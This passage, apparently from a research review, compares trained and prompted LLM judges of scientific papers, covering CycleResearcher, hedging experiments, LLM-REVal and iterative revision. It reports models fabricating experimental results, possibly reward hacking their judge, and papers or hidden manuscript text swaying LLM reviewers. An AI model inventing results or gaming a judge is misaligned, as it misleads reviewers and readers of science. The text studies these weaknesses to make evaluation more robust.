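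CycleResearcher also made up its experimental results, so the 4.8 is a rating of research that nobody carried out. Weng and colleagues state openly that they required made-up results to speed up training. Human researchers have to report what their experiments show, but CycleResearcher could report whatever made the paper convincing. CycleReviewer receives only the text and cannot check whether an experiment took place, so the training rewarded plausible results whether or not they were true.

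Weng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reward hacking, in which the writing model exploits weaknesses in the judge without improving the research, and propose updating the two models together in future. Their reinforcement learning raised the average score of unselected papers from 5.12 to 5.36, but CycleReviewer supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so some or all of this gain could be reward hacking. CycleReviewer does give lower scores for more obvious faults. When Weng and colleagues removed a term that stabilises training, CycleResearcher began to repeat itself and make serious errors, and its average score fell to 4.91.

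### Confident and hesitant wording

Prompted judges can also respond to features that have little to do with the research. Vasu and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in different styles, including one that sounded confident and one that sounded hesitant. They instructed the model to keep all results, numbers, citations and technical terms, and not to change the scope of any claim. In an example from their paper, the confident version uses "preserves" to describe a rewrite's effect on the scientific content, where the hesitant version uses "should, as far as possible, preserve".

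Six prompted models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. Vasu and colleagues counted a rating above 4.5 as an acceptance.

| Judge | Average, original | Average, confident | Average, hesitant | Papers rated higher when confident / hesitant | Papers accepted only when confident / hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20% / 8% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
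| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40% / 6% | 21.0% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36% / 27% | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52% / 9% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36% / 10% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55% / 19% | 19.6% / 7.9% |

All six models rated the confident versions higher, by 0.14 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for GLM 4.7. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed a decision, but only because they rated nearly every paper far above the threshold.

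Of the three closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed best with human reviewers, but wording also affected its decisions most. Some decisions change in each direction because of random variation between reviews. However, Claude accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hesitant version, so hesitant wording lowered its acceptance rate by about 18 percentage points. A judge's agreement with reviewers on ordinary papers is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to altered ones.

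Asking for a more confident rewrite doesn't necessarily raise a paper's score. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, by about 0.1 points. Claude and Gemini rated the originals higher. One possible reason is that the rewrites also removed all references to the appendix, as instructed, which may have made the papers look less complete.

The main effect is a penalty for hedging. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedges such as "may" or "suggests" per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. When Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, all three closed models gave lower ratings. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" significantly lowered only Claude's ratings. Most ICLR authors have few hedges to remove, but an unusually cautious author could lose several tenths of a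 point.

The hesitant rewrites may have changed the content, because "the results suggest" is a weaker claim than "the results show". A reviewer might reasonably think less of a paper whose authors seem unsure of their findings. The hesitant versions scored 0.895 out of 1 on an automatic check of factual consistency, the lowest of all the rewrites, although this rose to 0.935 when Vasu and colleagues removed hedges and emphatic words before comparing. No human reviewers rated the rewrites, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would penalise hedging less.

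Another pair of rewrites imitated native and non-native English. None of the six models gave either style significantly higher overall ratings. This is reassuring for authors who write in a second language, though both versions were free of the grammatical mistakes that many real drafts contain.

### Papers written by models

*LLM-REVal* compared 100 human-written ICLR papers with 100 papers written entirely by DeepSeek models from the same keywords. Like CycleResearcher, the models predicted the results of their experiments instead of running them. Simulated reviewers based on DeepSeek-R1 gave the machine-written papers an average score of 6.21 and the human-written ones 5.94. Among pairs of papers with the same keywords, the machine-written paper scored higher in 66% and the human-written one in 26%, and the rest were ties.

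DeepSeek-R1 had also supplied the research ideas, so its scores could reflect a bias towards its own work. But GPT-4o and a small Gemini model gave machine-written papers higher averages too, by 0.18 and 0.35 points on three of the ten topics.

The researchers then asked people to judge the 15 pairs with the largest score differences, in which the machine-written papers scored about 0.8 points higher on average. Two people judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written one 33.3%, even though the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human-written papers.

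These percentages correspond to 17 and 10 of 30 judgments, which are too few to show that people prefer human-written papers but enough to show that they didn't share the models' strong preference on these pairs. The disagreement is probably smaller on typical pairs, because these were chosen for having the largest score gaps, and that also selects the judge's largest errors, as best-of-N selection does.

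Writing style explains part of the preference. The researchers had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph without changing their content. After it had polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the simulated conference's acceptance threshold of 6.

Subject matter may also affect scores. Human-written papers whose abstracts contained more words such as "bias", "risk" and "limitation" tended to score lower, but this is only a correlation, and machine-written papers showed the opposite pattern. If the judge does penalise such words, authors would have a reason to play down the weaknesses of their work. Earlier studies cited in *LLM-REVal* also found that text hidden in manuscripts can sway LLM judges.

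### Revising a paper on a model's advice

An author can also revise a draft repeatedly in response to a model's reviews. Hatzel and colleagues automated this with 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main computational linguistics conferences. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, reviewed each paper and made an edit in response, for up to ten rounds. Papers received an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

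In one setting, the model could make only surface edits, such as clarifying or reorganising the text. A second setting neither prohibited nor encouraged deeper changes, and a third allowed anything that might help, including invented evidence. Hatzel and colleagues also had the model score the unedited papers repeatedly, to measure how much scores change by chance.

| Setting | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
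|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, scored again | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% |
| Surface edits only | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% |
| Deeper changes neither prohibited nor encouraged | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% |
| Anything allowed | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% |

The abstract reports that the edits raised the scores of 36% of the papers, but 27% scored higher without any edits. Surface edits added about 9 percentage points to the share of papers whose scores rose and took about 6 off the share whose scores fell. The effect was statistically clear but small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. For papers the conference had rejected, it was about a third of a standard deviation.

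Even this small gain may reflect a better paper rather than gaming, because clearer writing and better organisation can improve a paper. Hatzel and colleagues point out that human reviewers would have to read both versions to settle the question.

Surprisingly, the edits did not help more when the editing model was allowed to invent evidence. The model rarely fabricated anything, so this result doesn't show that the judge can detect fabrication. It mostly added details about methods, which may have introduced contradictions that counted against the paper in the next review.

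The same model served as editor and reviewer, but a real author doesn't know which model will judge the paper. *LLM-REVal* has some evidence on whether such gains carry over. In that study, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed machine-written papers it had previously scored below the acceptance threshold. After one revision based on its comments, their average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09.

| Judge | Before revision | After revision | Gain |
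|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, whose reviews guided the revision | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

Scores from the other three judges rose by an average of only 0.1 points. Part of DeepSeek-R1's larger gain is probably chance, since a paper chosen for its low score will tend to score higher the next time even if nobody changes it. Another part may come from revisions that suited DeepSeek-R1 in particular. However, two of the researchers compared passages before and after revision and found improvement on a little under half of the problems that rewriting could fix.

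### Whether trained or prompted judges hold up better

None of these four studies tests both a trained judge and a prompted judge on papers written or edited to raise a judge's score. Weng and colleagues compared the two only on ordinary ICLR submissions. CycleReviewer's failure looks worse than those of the prompted judges, because human ratings reversed its ordering of selected and accepted papers. But its test was also harder, because the selected papers were chosen from 100 drafts written by a model that had already learned from its scores. The prompted judges were mostly tested on papers that had been rewritten once or edited over a few rounds.

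Prompted judges would also be vulnerable to selection from 100 drafts. When Vasu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the same paper repeatedly, its ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If Claude rated 100 equally good papers once each, the highest rating would be about 1.2 points above the average through random variation alone, assuming the variation is roughly normal. Averaging several reviews of each paper would reduce this effect but not a consistent preference for a certain style.

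Rewording the instructions may not remove a preference for confident wording either. Vasu and colleagues tried shorter versions of their prompt with Claude on 126 papers, and it still rated the confident version higher at least seven times as often as the hesitant one. None of the prompts warned Claude about confident wording, so one that did might help.

CycleReviewer has a different weakness. It was trained on papers submitted to ICLR 2024, which generally described experiments that had been run, so its training data included few convincing but invented results. Training it on machine-written papers with human ratings might correct this, but the writing model could then learn to exploit other weaknesses, and the developers would need new human ratings each time.

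To compare the judges directly, researchers could have a large language model and a trained reward model each pick the best drafts from the same 100. Human reviewers would then rate those picks and some random drafts without knowing which were which. The better judge would be the one whose picks the reviewers rated further above the random drafts.
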